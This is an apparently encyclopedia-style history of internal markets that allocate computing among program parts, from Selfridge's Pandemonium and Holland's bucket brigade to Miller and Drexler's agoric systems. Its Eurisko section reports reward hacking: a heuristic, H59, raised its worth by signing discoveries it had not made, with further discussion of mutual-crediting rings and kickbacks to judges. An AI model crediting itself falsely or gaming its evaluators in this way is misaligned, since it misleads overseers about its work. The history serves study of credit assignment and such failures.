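# Internal markets that allocate computing resources among AI subagents

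## Buying computer time and dividing credit before 1975

An internal market is a way of running a computer program that has many parts and no central scheduler. The parts bid against one another for processor time and memory, pay one another for services, and multiply or disappear according to what they earn. Researchers have proposed and built such programs from simple if-then rules, ordinary software objects and, in recent years, running copies of large language models.

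A market of this kind must allocate scarce processor time and memory among the parts of a system that could use them. It must also determine how much each part contributed to a shared success or failure, because the system improves only if it keeps the parts that helped. This second problem is called credit assignment.

In these designs, an *agent*, or subagent, is one part of a larger system, such as a rule, a program or one running copy of a model, that can act, bid and hold currency. The word doesn't imply awareness or desires. The currency is normally just a number that the system stores for each agent. A *bid* is the amount an agent offers for something scarce, such as the next tenth of a second on the processor. *External reward* is payment that enters from outside when the system does what its owner pays for. An agent's *wealth* is its stored currency, which limits what it can bid.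 Many designs also use wealth for selection, deleting agents that have run out and copying agents that have plenty, often with small random changes.

An agent's wealth records the credit it has received and lets it buy future computing time. The scheme is attractive because agents that have proved useful get more of the machine without anyone having to rank them, but its weakness is that agents can also gain computing time from credit they did not earn. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed "agoric" systems with auctions for processor time and rent for memory. They compared processor time to labor or fuel and software objects to workers, but warned that the parallels are rough. Most of the ideas behind such systems had been written down well before 1988, though not in one place.

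### Selfridge's Pandemonium

Researchers designed programs whose parts compete before they designed programs whose parts make payments. In November 1958, Oliver Selfridge of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory presented a design for recognizing patterns, such as printed letters, at a symposium in Teddington, England. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) gives two reasons for building it from many small programs that run in parallel: handling data in parallel is often easier and more natural, and an engineer can modify "an assembly of quasi-independent modules" more easily than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

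Selfridge called the small programs demons, and Nilsson's history of artificial intelligence (2010) describes how they fit together. Each demon at the bottom checks the image for one feature, such as a horizontal bar or an arc of a circle, and "shouts" if it finds it. A shout is the strength of a program's output, which is greater when the match is more certain. Demons at the next level respond to particular combinations of shouts from below. The cognitive demons, near the top, stand for whole patterns such as the letter A or R, and a single decision demon picks the loudest of them.

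An outside process, not the demons themselves, sets the volume of each demon's output. It runs the whole assembly on sample images and records the percentage it gets right. It then tries small changes to the volumes, keeps the set of changes that raises the score most, and repeats until no small change raises it further. Selection then begins, with each demon's learned volume as the measure of its worth. The process deletes the demons with low volumes, randomly changes some of the others, combines pairs of worthy demons into offspring, and starts tuning again.

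A demon's volume is much like wealth in a market, since it reflects past usefulness and determines present influence. But there is no currency, and a demon can't make itself louder, because changes in volume depend only on the score of the whole assembly. This is strong protection against a demon that gains influence while hurting the system's performance, but it requires a lot of central testing. Twenty volume controls, each of which can go up, go down or stay put, give about 3.5 billion combinations. Adjusting the controls one at a time takes far fewer tests, but on hard problems most small changes don't affect the score, so the tuner can't tell which way to adjust them.

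Volume is also an imperfect measure of worth. If a demon's output makes no difference, the tuner leaves its volume where it started, so the demon could outlast a useful one that works best at a low volume. Selfridge said of the design that "people like it, but nobody uses it" in a 2006 conversation that Husbands published as *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*.

### Minsky and the million decisions

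Marvin Minsky, also at MIT, gave the credit-assignment problem its name. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, started from a case in which the problem does not arise. A machine makes a single choice, to turn left or right, and a trainer who wants it to turn right rewards it for doing so. If p is the probability that the machine turns right, each reward moves p part of the way toward 1:

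p(new) = θp + (1 − θ), where θ lies between 0 and 1.

With θ = 0.9, a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.55. There was only one decision, so it is clear what the reward was for.

In chess, the result comes only at the end, after the program has made a vast number of internal decisions. If the program wins, Minsky asked, "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" He argued that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, works only in special machines whose parts are independent enough of one another, and that such machines are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Where decisions build on other decisions, a learner that divides credit this way would need an enormous amount of running time.

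Friedberg wrote a program meant to learn to write other programs. It generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer, ran each on a small task, and after a success made every instruction in the successful program more likely to reappear in the same position. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Later modifications, along with some useful instructions supplied at the start, brought it to only a little worse than chance, and the experimenters took this as a sign that the reinforcement mechanism could be a basis for a learning machine. Minsky disagreed, arguing that the modifications had brought the results closer to those of chance merely by making the search more random. The underlying fault was that the scheme gave credit to single instructions, when credit for a working program belongs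 to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. The scheme therefore reinforced an instruction that did nothing in a successful program as much as the instructions that made the program work.

Minsky's remedy was to define success locally. Allen Newell, who was designing a chess program, had doubted that "win, lose, or draw" contains enough information to learn from. He proposed breaking the game into goals and subgoals and reinforcing the subgoals of any goal the program achieved. Arthur Samuel's checkers program instead scored the position directly at each move, scored it again by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference between the two scores as an error signal, so it could learn at every move without waiting for the end of the game. Holland's bucket brigade later did something comparable by having rules pay one another in a currency.

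In the same paper, Minsky described a danger of local reward. Suppose a machine contains a unit that learns which signals have tended to accompany the trainer's reward, and then issues reward itself whenever those signals appear. The machine can then give itself partial reward for intermediate steps, such as solving a subproblem. If the unit can also learn from its own reward signals, the machine might learn to handle chains of subproblems. But learning from its own rewards creates a feedback loop that the designer must stabilize, and the machine's values "may drift to a 'nonadaptive' condition". An internal market can have the same problem when payments between agents lose their connection to the external reward.

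Minsky also saw that even a parallel computer, which in 1961 was "yet to be conceived," would need a way to divide its resources, because it could not apply all its methods to all its problems at once. Minsky suggested estimating how much solving each subproblem would help the main goal and how much effort it would probably take. The Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, used a simpler method, mostly taking subproblems in the order in which it had generated them. Its designers had found that extra rules for guiding the search took computing time to administer, as an auction would, and that the balance between the time they used and the time they saved was delicate when memory was nearly full.

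### Sutherland's auction of computer time

Operators of shared machines had to allocate scarce computing every day. Timesharing, which lets many people use one computer as if each had it alone, emerged in the early 1960s because mainframe time was expensive and because the older practice of submitting jobs in batches forced users to fit their schedules to the machine's, according to the Computer History Museum's *Timesharing*. It did not add computing capacity, so some users still had to wait at busy hours.

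*A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) describes an auction in which people bid tokens for future periods on a computer. The administrator gave each user tokens according to the priority of their work. A higher bid displaced a lower one, and users could not trade tokens with one another.

Suppose an important project holds 200 tokens and a student holds 50. The student bids 40 for two hours tomorrow afternoon, but the project bids 45 for the same hours and displaces the student. The student can go up to 50, which the project can easily beat, or find an hour that fewer people want, perhaps early in the morning, and get it for much less. The administrator only has to decide once how much each user's work matters in general, and the users then decide which hours are worth the most to them.

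The ban on trading keeps that first decision in force. If users could sell tokens, a low-priority user could end up with a high-priority user's claim on the machine. But the ban also prevents users from earning tokens by doing useful work for one another. The auction allocates computer time, but the administrator alone assigns credit, so tokens in Sutherland's scheme reflect the administrator's opinion of a project and not how well the project is going.

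According to a University of Florida survey cited by CommerceNet, an organization that promoted electronic commerce, computational markets can be traced to this auction. The auction had few immediate successors. Nielsen (1970), in the subtitle of *The allocation of computer resources*, was still asking whether pricing was the answer, and for most computer scientists it was not. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005), judged that pricing schemes had been too complex for the benefit they brought. The users of a timesharing system mostly cooperated, and a single organization mostly controlled the machine, so researchers went back to keeping the processor busy through clever scheduling.

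This explanation is awkward for internal markets, because a program made of many agents usually has a single owner too, who could simply schedule the parts instead of holding an auction among them. The best reply is probably that scheduling requires knowing what each part is worth, and the owner of a learning system often doesn't know. A market might reveal this, provided that the money reaches the parts that deserve it.

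Shneidman and colleagues also list the ways artificial currencies fail. Heavy users run out of currency and can't buy more resources. Users who hoard currency or leave with it reduce the supply for everyone else. New users who arrive with a starting balance cause inflation. These failures can also occur when the bidders are AI agents. For example, a system that creates new currency for every newly copied agent will cause inflation.

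### Three agents and one reward

Suppose a hypothetical system earns an external reward of 100 whenever it solves a problem, and splits the reward equally among the agents active at the time. Three agents are active. Two do the work, each using computing time that costs 10. The third stays active without working, at a cost of 1. Each agent receives 33.3, so the workers net 23.3 each and the idle agent nets 32.3.

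If the system now copies whichever agent has the highest income, it copies the idle one. Suppose that it does this after every problem, and that each copy joins in the next split:

| Idle agents | Net income of each worker | Net income of each idle agent | Reward minus all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | – | 80 |
| 1 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 79 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 15.7 | 76 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 72 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 8.1 | 71 |

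The owner would notice little at first, because the problems still get solved and each idle agent adds only 1 to the bill. With the ninth idle agent, however, the workers begin to lose money on every problem they solve. Once their savings run out, the system deletes them, and the reward stops for everybody.

In general, if n agents split a reward R equally and agent i has costs c, its net income is R/n − c. Every agent receives the same R/n, so their ranking depends only on costs, and selecting agents by income favors those that do as little as possible. If computing time were free, all three agents would earn 33.3, and income would not distinguish the workers from the idler. Repeating the task does not help either, because the idle agent is present at every success.

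Paying agents in proportion to the computing time they use corrects the equal split's bias toward idleness but favors waste instead. The workers would net 37.6 each and the idle agent 3.8. But if one worker runs twice as long as it needs to, its cost rises to 20 and its share of the reward to 64.5, for a net income of 44.5. The other worker's net income drops to 22.3, even though it has changed nothing. Under either rule, the system would copy the wrong agent, and the agent's income would not show why. Designers of any internal market that lets income decide which agents survive therefore have to work out which payment rules make the agent that earns the most also the one that serves the system best.

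## Holland's bucket brigade, in which rules pay one another (1975–1989)

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed a payment scheme for classifier systems, which are programs whose agents are simple if-then rules called classifiers. Each classifier pays the classifiers whose output it has just used. An external reward goes to the last classifier in a sequence, and over many repetitions these payments pass it back toward the first. Holland called the scheme the bucket brigade, after a line of people who pass buckets of water from hand to hand.

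Holland's 1975 book on adaptation introduced genetic algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by copying and recombining the best ones. In 1978 he and Judith Reitman published the first working classifier system. It distributed rewards more simply than the later bucket brigade did. When a reward arrived, every rule that had been active since the previous reward got a share, and earlier rules usually got less. Holland and Burks's patent application of June 1984, *Adaptive computing system capable of learning and discovery*, described the later design, which used the bucket brigade.

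### Rules that read and write messages

A classifier system stores a list of rules and a list of messages. Each message is a fixed-length string of 0s and 1s. Some messages come from sensors, and the rules produce the rest. A rule has one or more conditions and an action, each a string of 0s, 1s and #s as long as a message. In a condition, # matches either digit, so 1## matches four messages (100, 101, 110 and 111) and 1#1 matches only two. In an action, # copies the digit in that position from the message that met the rule's first condition. For example, given the messages 10100 and 11011, the rule "if ##100 and 11#11, then #0#00" produces 10100.

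The system runs in cycles:

1. It compares every rule with every message on the list.
2. Each rule whose conditions all find a match drafts a new message and bids for a place on the next list. The bid is proportional to the rule's strength, which is the field's word for wealth, and to its specificity, the number of 0s and 1s in its conditions.
3. The next list has limited room, so the system keeps the messages with the highest bids and discards the others.
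4. Each winning rule pays its bid to the rules that wrote the messages it matched. If there are several suppliers, they share the payment equally.
5. Some messages control the system's actions. When an action reaches a goal, the system adds the external reward to the strength of every rule active at that moment.

Holland and Burks illustrated this with a simulated robot that looks for an object. When the sensors report the object to the left of center, one rule writes message 4. Another rule matches message 4 and writes message 8, which turns the robot's field of vision 15 degrees to the left. This repeats until the object is centered. Other rules then point the robot in the direction it is looking, drive it forward and stop it beside the object. The rule that writes message 4 never moves anything, so it can usually earn only what other rules pay for its message.

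Because rules do not refer to one another by name or address, a new rule can join an existing sequence by matching a message that another rule writes. This lets a genetic algorithm add rules while the system runs. The algorithm might take the four strongest rules as parents and replace the four weakest with their offspring. The parents stay in the system. Its main operation, crossover, cuts two parents at the same random position and exchanges the pieces. If it cuts 11#0## and 0#1#01 after the third symbol, the offspring are 11##01 and 0#10##. The algorithm also occasionally changes a single symbol at random. A rule therefore needs strength both to win a place on the message list and to survive.

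### Three rules in a chain

Leaving specificity aside, a rule that acts has its strength updated as follows:

new strength = old strength − bid + income, where bid = b × old strength

The constant b lies between 0 and 1. If a rule's income stays the same, its strength settles at income divided by b, where its bid equals its income. With b = 0.1 and an income of 100, strength settles at 1,000, and each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. A rule whose strength has settled makes no further profit because it pays out everything it receives. Its strength then measures how much it earns each time it acts.

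Suppose rule A responds to the sensors and writes a message for rule B, B writes a message for rule C, and C takes an action that earns an external reward of 100. All three start with a strength of 100, and each bids a fraction b = 0.1 of its strength. On the first pass, every rule bids 10. A and B each pay 10 and receive 10, while C pays 10 and receives 100, which raises its strength to 190. A's payment leaves the system because A bought its message from the sensors. On the second pass, C bids 19, so B ends with 100 − 10 + 19 = 109.

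| Passes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| 10 | 163 | 338 | 686 |
| 25 | 517 | 756 | 935 |
| 50 | 899 | 970 | 995 |
| Settled | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Credit moves back one rule per pass, but only a little at first. C's strength rises above 500 after 6 passes, B's after 15 and A's after 25. By the same arithmetic, the first rule in a chain of ten would need more than 90 passes to reach that level.

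All three rules end up equally strong. Grefenstette proved in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (1988) that this holds for a chain of any length. At equilibrium each rule pays what it receives, so all the bids are equal, and therefore all the strengths are too. Payments inside the chain only move strength between rules. Once the strengths have settled, 100 enters at C and 100 leaves at A on each pass, and the three rules together hold 3,000.

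### Suppliers and customers

Holland thought of each rule as a middleman in an economy, which Smith (2008) analyzed in *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems*. A rule spends part of its wealth on an input message and then offers its own output message for sale. The environment sells the first messages in a sequence and buys the last. A rule that keeps buying messages but cannot sell its own loses a fraction b of its wealth each time.

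Holland argued that wealth should collect in sequences of rules that end in external reward, even though no part of the system records which rules took part. A rule profits only if its customers pay it more than it pays its suppliers. Those customers can keep paying only if they have profitable customers of their own, and so on down the line to a rule that earns the external reward. Rules can't manipulate the auction by bidding too high or too low, because the system computes every bid from a fixed formula. A rule's income depends on which messages it matches and what it writes.

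However, the argument shows only that a rule needs profitable customers. A customer may earn its profits when it uses other rules' messages, and it can then keep paying a supplier whose messages lead to no reward.

The bucket brigade is closely related to temporal-difference learning, a family of methods that Richard Sutton analyzed in 1988. A temporal-difference learner predicts how much reward will follow from its present situation. One step later it makes a new prediction and moves the old one toward it, without waiting for the final outcome, much as Arthur Samuel's checkers program had done. In its simplest form the update is:

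V(now) ← V(now) + α [r + V(next) − V(now)]

Here V is the predicted reward, r is any reward received during the step, and α sets how far each prediction moves. Grefenstette multiplied incomes by b, so that in his version strength settles at the size of the reward itself. If rule j acts immediately after rule i and there is no external reward in between, the strength of i changes like this:

S(i) ← S(i) + b [S(j) − S(i)]

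The two updates have the same form, with b in place of α, but Grefenstette noted an important difference. Sutton's methods stored a prediction for each state of the environment, whereas the bucket brigade stores one for each rule. This seemed to him an advantage, because most problems have too many states to store a number for each. But a rule then has only one strength for all the situations in which it acts, however different their outcomes.

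### Grefenstette's comparison with profit-sharing

To find out how much this matters, Grefenstette compared the bucket brigade with a method he called the profit-sharing plan, adapted from Holland and Reitman's 1978 system. Profit-sharing updates strengths only when an external reward ends the episode. Each rule that acted during the episode then loses one bid, equal to b times its strength, and gains b times the reward. With b = 0.1, a reward of 500 raises a rule's strength from 100 to 100 − 10 + 50 = 140. A rule's strength moves toward the average reward of the episodes in which it acts.

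The first test was a small problem with ten states and seven rules. Only one rule acted at a time, and every episode lasted three steps. On average, half of the episodes began at a starting point from which the rules always reached a reward of 1,000, with rule R6 making the last move. The others began at a second starting point, where the highest possible reward was 300. On that route, R4 and R5 competed for the second step. R5 led to the reward of 300, while R4 led to a state where R6 also applied but earned nothing. Grefenstette compared R6 to a move in the board game Othello that wins from one position and loses from another.

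He set all strengths to 100 and b to 0.1, switched off the genetic algorithm and ran each method for 1,000 episodes. The strengths of these three rules came out as follows:

| Rule | Outcome when it acts | Profit-sharing | Bucket brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0 | 4 | 644 |
| R5 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| R6 | 1,000 on one route, 0 on the other | 999 | 531 |

Under the bucket brigade, R6 paid R4 from its earnings on the other route. R4 became more than twice as strong as R5, although R4 never led to reward. Since each rule's chance of acting was proportional to its bid, R4 would win about two out of three contests with R5 at these strengths. The system earned an average of 526 per episode, out of a possible 650. With profit-sharing it earned 628, because R4 lost its strength and almost stopped acting.

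A rule that harms the system can therefore earn the most in a bucket brigade, even when no rule bids strategically. Grefenstette cited Thomas Westerdale's description of the bucket brigade as a scheme that rewards subgoals. In this case, the system paid R4 for reaching a state in which a successful rule could act, whether or not that rule would succeed there. Minsky had warned in 1961 that a machine that rewards its own intermediate steps could drift toward the wrong values.

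In a larger test, the system had to cross a grid of 288 states in eight steps, moving left, straight or right at each one. The 32 final states gave rewards between 0 and 1,000, with an average of 250. From some starting points, the system could reach the best final states only by moving in the right direction from the beginning. This time the genetic algorithm was on, and the system had room for 128 of the 19,683 possible rules. The final rule sets earned an average of 632 with profit-sharing and 468 with the bucket brigade, compared with 250 for random moves. Grefenstette did not consider these results conclusive because they depended on settings that nobody had much experience tuning.

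Both tests also favored profit-sharing because only one rule acted at each step. No rule could collect a share of the reward just by being active while others did the work, as the idle agent did under the equal split. Profit-sharing assumes a single chain of active rules, and Grefenstette doubted that it would work well when many rules act at once. The bucket brigade needs no record of which rules acted during the episode, so it is easier to run on parallel hardware. Holland's full design allowed many rules to act at once, but it gave the external reward to all the rules active when it arrived. Eric Baum later identified this as a weakness in his work on artificial economies.

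### Attempts to speed up credit and improve the bidding

Classifier systems had some early successes. Lashon Booker used one to control a simulated creature, and David Goldberg used one to control the flow of gas through a pipeline. Long sequences of actions were harder. Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, argued that the bucket brigade might not adequately reinforce them, and proposed organizing behavior into levels with a short chain at each level. In Grefenstette's example, entering a restaurant, getting a table and eating form one chain, while finding the door and opening it form another. Credit then doesn't have to travel far in any one chain, even when the whole sequence is long.

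Rick Riolo, also at Michigan, added "bridge" rules, which become active near the start of a chain and stay active until the reward arrives, so they can collect it and pay the early rules directly. In Riolo's experiments, credit assignment over long chains had been difficult without them. Holland and Burks, in their second patent, *Method of controlling a classifier system*, proposed that the system build such shortcuts automatically. When two rules acted in succession and the second received a large payment, the system would create new rules linking the first rule's input directly to the second rule's action.

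The second patent also changed how strength enters and leaves the system. Under the basic scheme only winners pay, so a useless rule that never wins a place on the message list keeps its strength indefinitely. To deal with this, Holland and Burks proposed three taxes: one on all rules, one on rules whose conditions match, and one on rules that win. The second tax falls most heavily on rules with very general conditions, since they match most often. The taxes go to a treasury, which pays the external rewards and gives new rules their starting strength, so total strength stays constant and copying a rule does not cause inflation. A less clearly beneficial change made a rule's bid depend partly on what its suppliers had bid, so a rule of modest strength could bid high because its suppliers had.

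The bidding was meant to produce default hierarchies, in which a general rule handles most cases and a more specific rule outbids it in the exceptions. Holland and Burks multiplied bids by specificity partly to give specific rules this advantage, but the formula for updating strength removes it. Suppose a general rule bids 2 percent of its strength, a specific rule bids 6 percent, and each earns 60 whenever it acts. Their strengths settle at 3,000 and 1,000, so both bid 60. The specific rule no longer outbids the general one, and because it has only a third of the general rule's strength, it is also less likely to be copied.

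If the general rule makes mistakes in the exceptional cases, its average income falls, and so does its bid. The specific rule then wins those cases. But the general rule then stops making those mistakes, so its income recovers until the bids are equal again. Default hierarchies were also unstable in Smith's later mathematical model.

A year after his paper on hierarchies, Wilson tested these mechanisms in a simplified classifier system and reported the results in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*. He concluded that specificity should not affect the amount a rule pays. In the example above, both rules would then settle at the same strength, and the specific rule could still bid more. He also found that competition between bids, which was supposed to make the system choose well, did not improve performance. Nor did it encourage default hierarchies, though these did form under a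 somewhat different algorithm. Wilson cautioned that the standard system might behave differently.

In *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment*, Liepins and colleagues (1989) combined the bucket brigade with a step that averages credit backward along a sequence and another that joins rules into larger units. The combination did better on simple mazes, and they noticed that it resembled one of Sutton's temporal-difference methods.

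### Rules that depend on one another and compete for copies

In 1989 Wilson and Goldberg published *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems*, which summarized the results so far and suggested further work. One problem they discussed comes from using strength for two purposes. The rules in a chain depend on one another to earn anything, but the genetic algorithm ranks them against one another to select which to copy and which to delete.

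After ten passes through the chain of A, B and C, C has a strength of 686 and A has 163. If the genetic algorithm runs at that point, it is likely to copy C and may well delete A. But C acts only when B has written a message, and B acts only when A has, so without A the whole chain stops earning, including the new copy of C.

Waiting for the strengths to settle would protect A but would not solve the problem for the whole system. In Grefenstette's first test, R5 and the rule that followed it both settled at 300 under the bucket brigade, the lowest strengths of the seven rules. Yet the reward of 300 on that route depended on both, since the competing rule R4 led to no reward. A genetic algorithm that deleted the two weakest rules would have removed both and kept R4. Later research studied a closely related failure involving overgeneral rules, which act in too many situations but receive enough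 reward to avoid deletion.

Wilson and Goldberg suggested letting rules form "corporations," which the genetic algorithm would copy or delete as a unit. Wasielewska and Seredyński (2006), in *Learning Classifier Systems*, note that Tomlinson and Bull later added corporations to two of Wilson's systems from the 1990s. Those systems used updates based on Q-learning, a temporal-difference method, in place of the original bucket brigade.

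Grefenstette had already tested a more thorough form of group selection. LS-1, a program Stephen Smith wrote in 1980, treated a complete list of rules as one candidate and copied or deleted the whole list according to its total score. Rules on the same list therefore never competed with one another for copies. On the grid of 288 states, a version of LS-1 that chose at random between competing rules earned 724, more than either system that selected rules one by one. A version that used profit-sharing to choose between them earned 791.

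The best of Grefenstette's systems, RUDI, earned 943 out of a possible 1,000. It used profit-sharing to decide which rule should act, whole-list scores to decide which lists to copy, and bucket-brigade strengths to sort the rules in each list before crossover. Rules that often act in the same chain tend toward similar strengths under the bucket brigade, so sorting put rules that worked together next to one another and made them more likely to pass to the same offspring. Like Selfridge's Pandemonium, RUDI required a lot of testing. Each run scored 2,500 rule lists on 20 tasks apiece, or 50,000 episodes in all.

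## Eurisko's self-crediting rule and the case for conserved money (1981–1988)

In Holland's classifier systems, a rule gained strength only when another rule or the environment paid it. Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University from 1976, gave each rule a score that other rules could raise or lower without any payment, and that helped decide which rules ran. One of the first rules the program wrote reached nearly the maximum score by putting its own name on discoveries it had not made. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) used this case to argue that agents should compete for computing time with money that none of them can create.

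### How Eurisko divided its time

Eurisko's predecessor, AM, explored elementary mathematics with several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One was to start work on a concept by finding examples of it. AM kept adding concepts, but its heuristics stayed the same and suited the new concepts less and less well. The share of good concepts among its discoveries fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984). Lenat therefore designed Eurisko to apply heuristics to heuristics.

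*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a store of concepts, each with labeled slots for facts about it. One slot holds a number called Worth, from 0 to 1,000. When Eurisko designed fleets for a war game, energy guns started with a worth of 500. Simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armor to make the guns useless, and the guns' worth fell to 100. Heuristics were also concepts with their own worths, so a heuristic could work on a ship, a mathematical function or another heuristic.

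The program divided its time in three nested steps. It picked a topic, such as games or number theory, then the highest-rated task on that topic's list, and then the heuristics to apply to the task. It also limited the time and memory the task could use. When several heuristics applied, it preferred, other things being equal, those that were more specific, ran faster or had more worth.

Heuristics also judged concepts and other heuristics. One that Lenat describes in a companion paper raised the interest rating of any concept that made a normally slow operation fast. Another recommended generalizing whatever had often succeeded. A heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so a third heuristic loosened H12's first test by changing an AND to an OR. The new version passed the test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules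 against such changes. Each rule had only some chance of taking effect until its record was clearer.

Worth resembled wealth in that it gave a heuristic more chances to run. But running didn't use up worth, and a heuristic that raised another's worth lost none of its own. Eurisko did lower the worth of concepts that had used time without producing results, but its rules had access to all of its code, including the code that made these reductions.

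### The rule that signed other rules' work

The worth of one Eurisko rule, H59, quickly rose to 999. Lenat examined the rule but could not see why it scored so well. He then monitored it as it ran and found that whenever a new conjecture with high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko rated heuristics by their discoveries, so each false credit raised H59's worth.

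Lenat found this kind of fault particularly hard to prevent, because any safeguard would be more code that the rules could change. The eventual remedy was a small protected "meta-level" that the rest of the program could not modify. A second fault, which arose during one experiment, was a new heuristic for eliminating all heuristics that the program had written. It needed no remedy, because that heuristic was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated.

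Besides false credit, infinite loops also wasted the machine's time. Miller and Drexler cite a report by Lenat that Eurisko consistently found ways to enter them in long runs. Johnson describes one kind, in which a "mutant" heuristic did little except trigger itself again.

All the accounts of H59 probably go back to Lenat, but they differ slightly. H59 signed conjectures in Lenat's version, concepts in Johnson's, and heuristics in Miller and Drexler's. Other researchers had little chance to check these accounts because Lenat did not share Eurisko's code. AM had already drawn criticism for being hard to check. Ritchie and Hanna (*AM*, 1984) called the program's techniques "somewhat obscure," and Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, later called it a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Lenat's descriptions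 were still detailed enough for Kenneth Haase at MIT to build the first version of a similar program, Cyrano, almost directly from them (Haase, *Discovery Systems*, 1987).

White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, reports finding the code in a public archive of Stanford files that had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Another programmer, seveno4, in *EURISKO*, has published a version that runs on current computers, so researchers can now test whether rules like H59 reappear. The mechanism is plausible because if the program scores rules by a record of who discovered what, and rules can write to that record, a rule that adds its own name will score higher.

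### Claims from nothing

Miller and Drexler, who worked at the Xerox research center in Palo Alto and at MIT, traced the problem to Eurisko's worth score, which they called interestingness. Worth was a claim on processor time, and a heuristic could create more worth by rating something as valuable. Eurisko could therefore evolve parasites, which they defined as systems that consume resources and return nothing of value. The other agents bear almost all of the loss when a parasite uses processor time, so nothing discourages it from using more.

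Even if a heuristic is forbidden from raising its own worth, two heuristics can raise each other's, and a longer ring is harder to detect. Miller and Drexler also described "kickbacks" to judges. Suppose heuristic J often judges heuristic H to be valuable. If a random change to H happens to raise J's worth, J will run more often and so raise H's worth more often. The kickback gives more influence to a judge that already favored H, without changing its verdict. This requires no planning, because selection preserves the change once it has occurred.

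Lenat's protected meta-level could stop this self-crediting only if it contained every heuristic that assigned worth. But the program could then no longer improve its standards or adapt them as the rest of the system changed, and Lenat had built Eurisko after AM to give it that ability.

It is uncertain how much Eurisko would have lost if its judges had been frozen. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. In an earlier *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1986) judged that Lenat's plan to let heuristics keep one another effective had partly given way to general principles built into the program, though the heuristics still had a pivotal role. Freezing the judges might therefore have done Eurisko fairly little harm. It would do more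 harm in a system meant to run for years on changing problems.

### Which strategies survive

Miller and Drexler used the biological concept of an *evolutionarily stable* strategy to predict which agents would take over under a given set of rules. Once such a strategy dominates a population, no other strategy can invade. They illustrated it with Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

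In matches of 200 rounds, "suckers" always cooperate, "con men" always defect, and TIT FOR TAT cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. In a population of suckers, a con man earns 1,000 points per match while suckers earn 600 against one another, so con men spread. In a population of TIT FOR TAT players, a con man earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of 204, while TIT FOR TAT players earn 600 against one another, so con men die out.

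Con men earn 200 per match against one another, and a lone TIT FOR TAT player among them earns only 199. But if TIT FOR TAT players make up a share p of the population, they average 199 + 401p and the con men average 200 + 4p. TIT FOR TAT is ahead once p exceeds 1/397, so three such players in a population of a thousand are enough to start replacing the con men.

Miller and Drexler applied the term more loosely than biologists do, to broad classes of strategy such as "nice and retaliatory." (TIT FOR TAT alone would not strictly qualify, since suckers score just as well among its players and can become more common by chance.) They then compared several systems:

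| System | What competes | Measure of success | What the rules favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournaments | Strategies | Points | Being nice and retaliatory |
| Biology | Genes | Population, biomass, free energy | "Teeth and armor" |
| Eurisko | Heuristics | Interestingness | Self-reward |
| Human markets | Firms and business methods | Net worth | Being productive and wary |
| Proposed software markets | Programs | Net worth | Being productive and wary |

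In biology, animals can take what they need by force, so predators evolve better weapons and prey evolve better defenses. Plants have an arms race too. Trees put much of their energy into trunks to shade their neighbors, whereas plants that cooperated efficiently would cover the ground like grass or moss.

In Miller and Drexler's idealized market, nobody can take a resource without its owner's consent. Human societies enforce this rule imperfectly, mostly by punishing thieves afterward. Software can make theft impossible through encapsulation, which lets one program send requests to another but not reach into its memory. An agent that can't steal has to offer something that others will buy, so the market rewards productive agents. Sellers can still cheat, but buyers that check what they get will prosper at the expense of those that don't, and dishonest sellers will then lose their customers.

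Miller and Drexler presented most of these conclusions as hypotheses to test by running such systems and opening them to outside contributors. Their caution was justified, because a software economy is harder to predict than the two-move game in Axelrod's tournaments, and experts could not predict what would succeed even there. Most of the game theorists who entered knew the rules and still submitted strategies that were not nice, meaning that they would sometimes defect first.

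### Why a closed group goes broke

The argument for conserved money is on firmer ground. Suppose that what one agent pays another receives, that every agent pays for the computing resources it uses, and that no agent can spend more than it has. Take any group of agents and let W be its total wealth. When one member pays another an amount x, the first loses x and the second gains x, so W stays the same. Only dealings with the outside can change it:

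W(next) = W(now) + income from outside − payments to outside

The group's outside payments include charges for processor time and memory. If the group has no outside income and pays at least c in these charges at every step, its money W runs out within W/c steps.

For example, three heuristics start with 30 each, for a total of 90. At every step each one pays the next 10, or whatever it has left, so the money goes around in a circle. Each also pays 1 for computing time. The group therefore loses 3 per step and is broke after 30 steps, however large the payments in the circle are. In a system like Eurisko, where heuristics can assert value, each of the three could instead raise the next one's score by 10 at every step without losing anything:

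| Step | Total score, if heuristics can assert value | Total wealth, if money is conserved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 390 | 60 |
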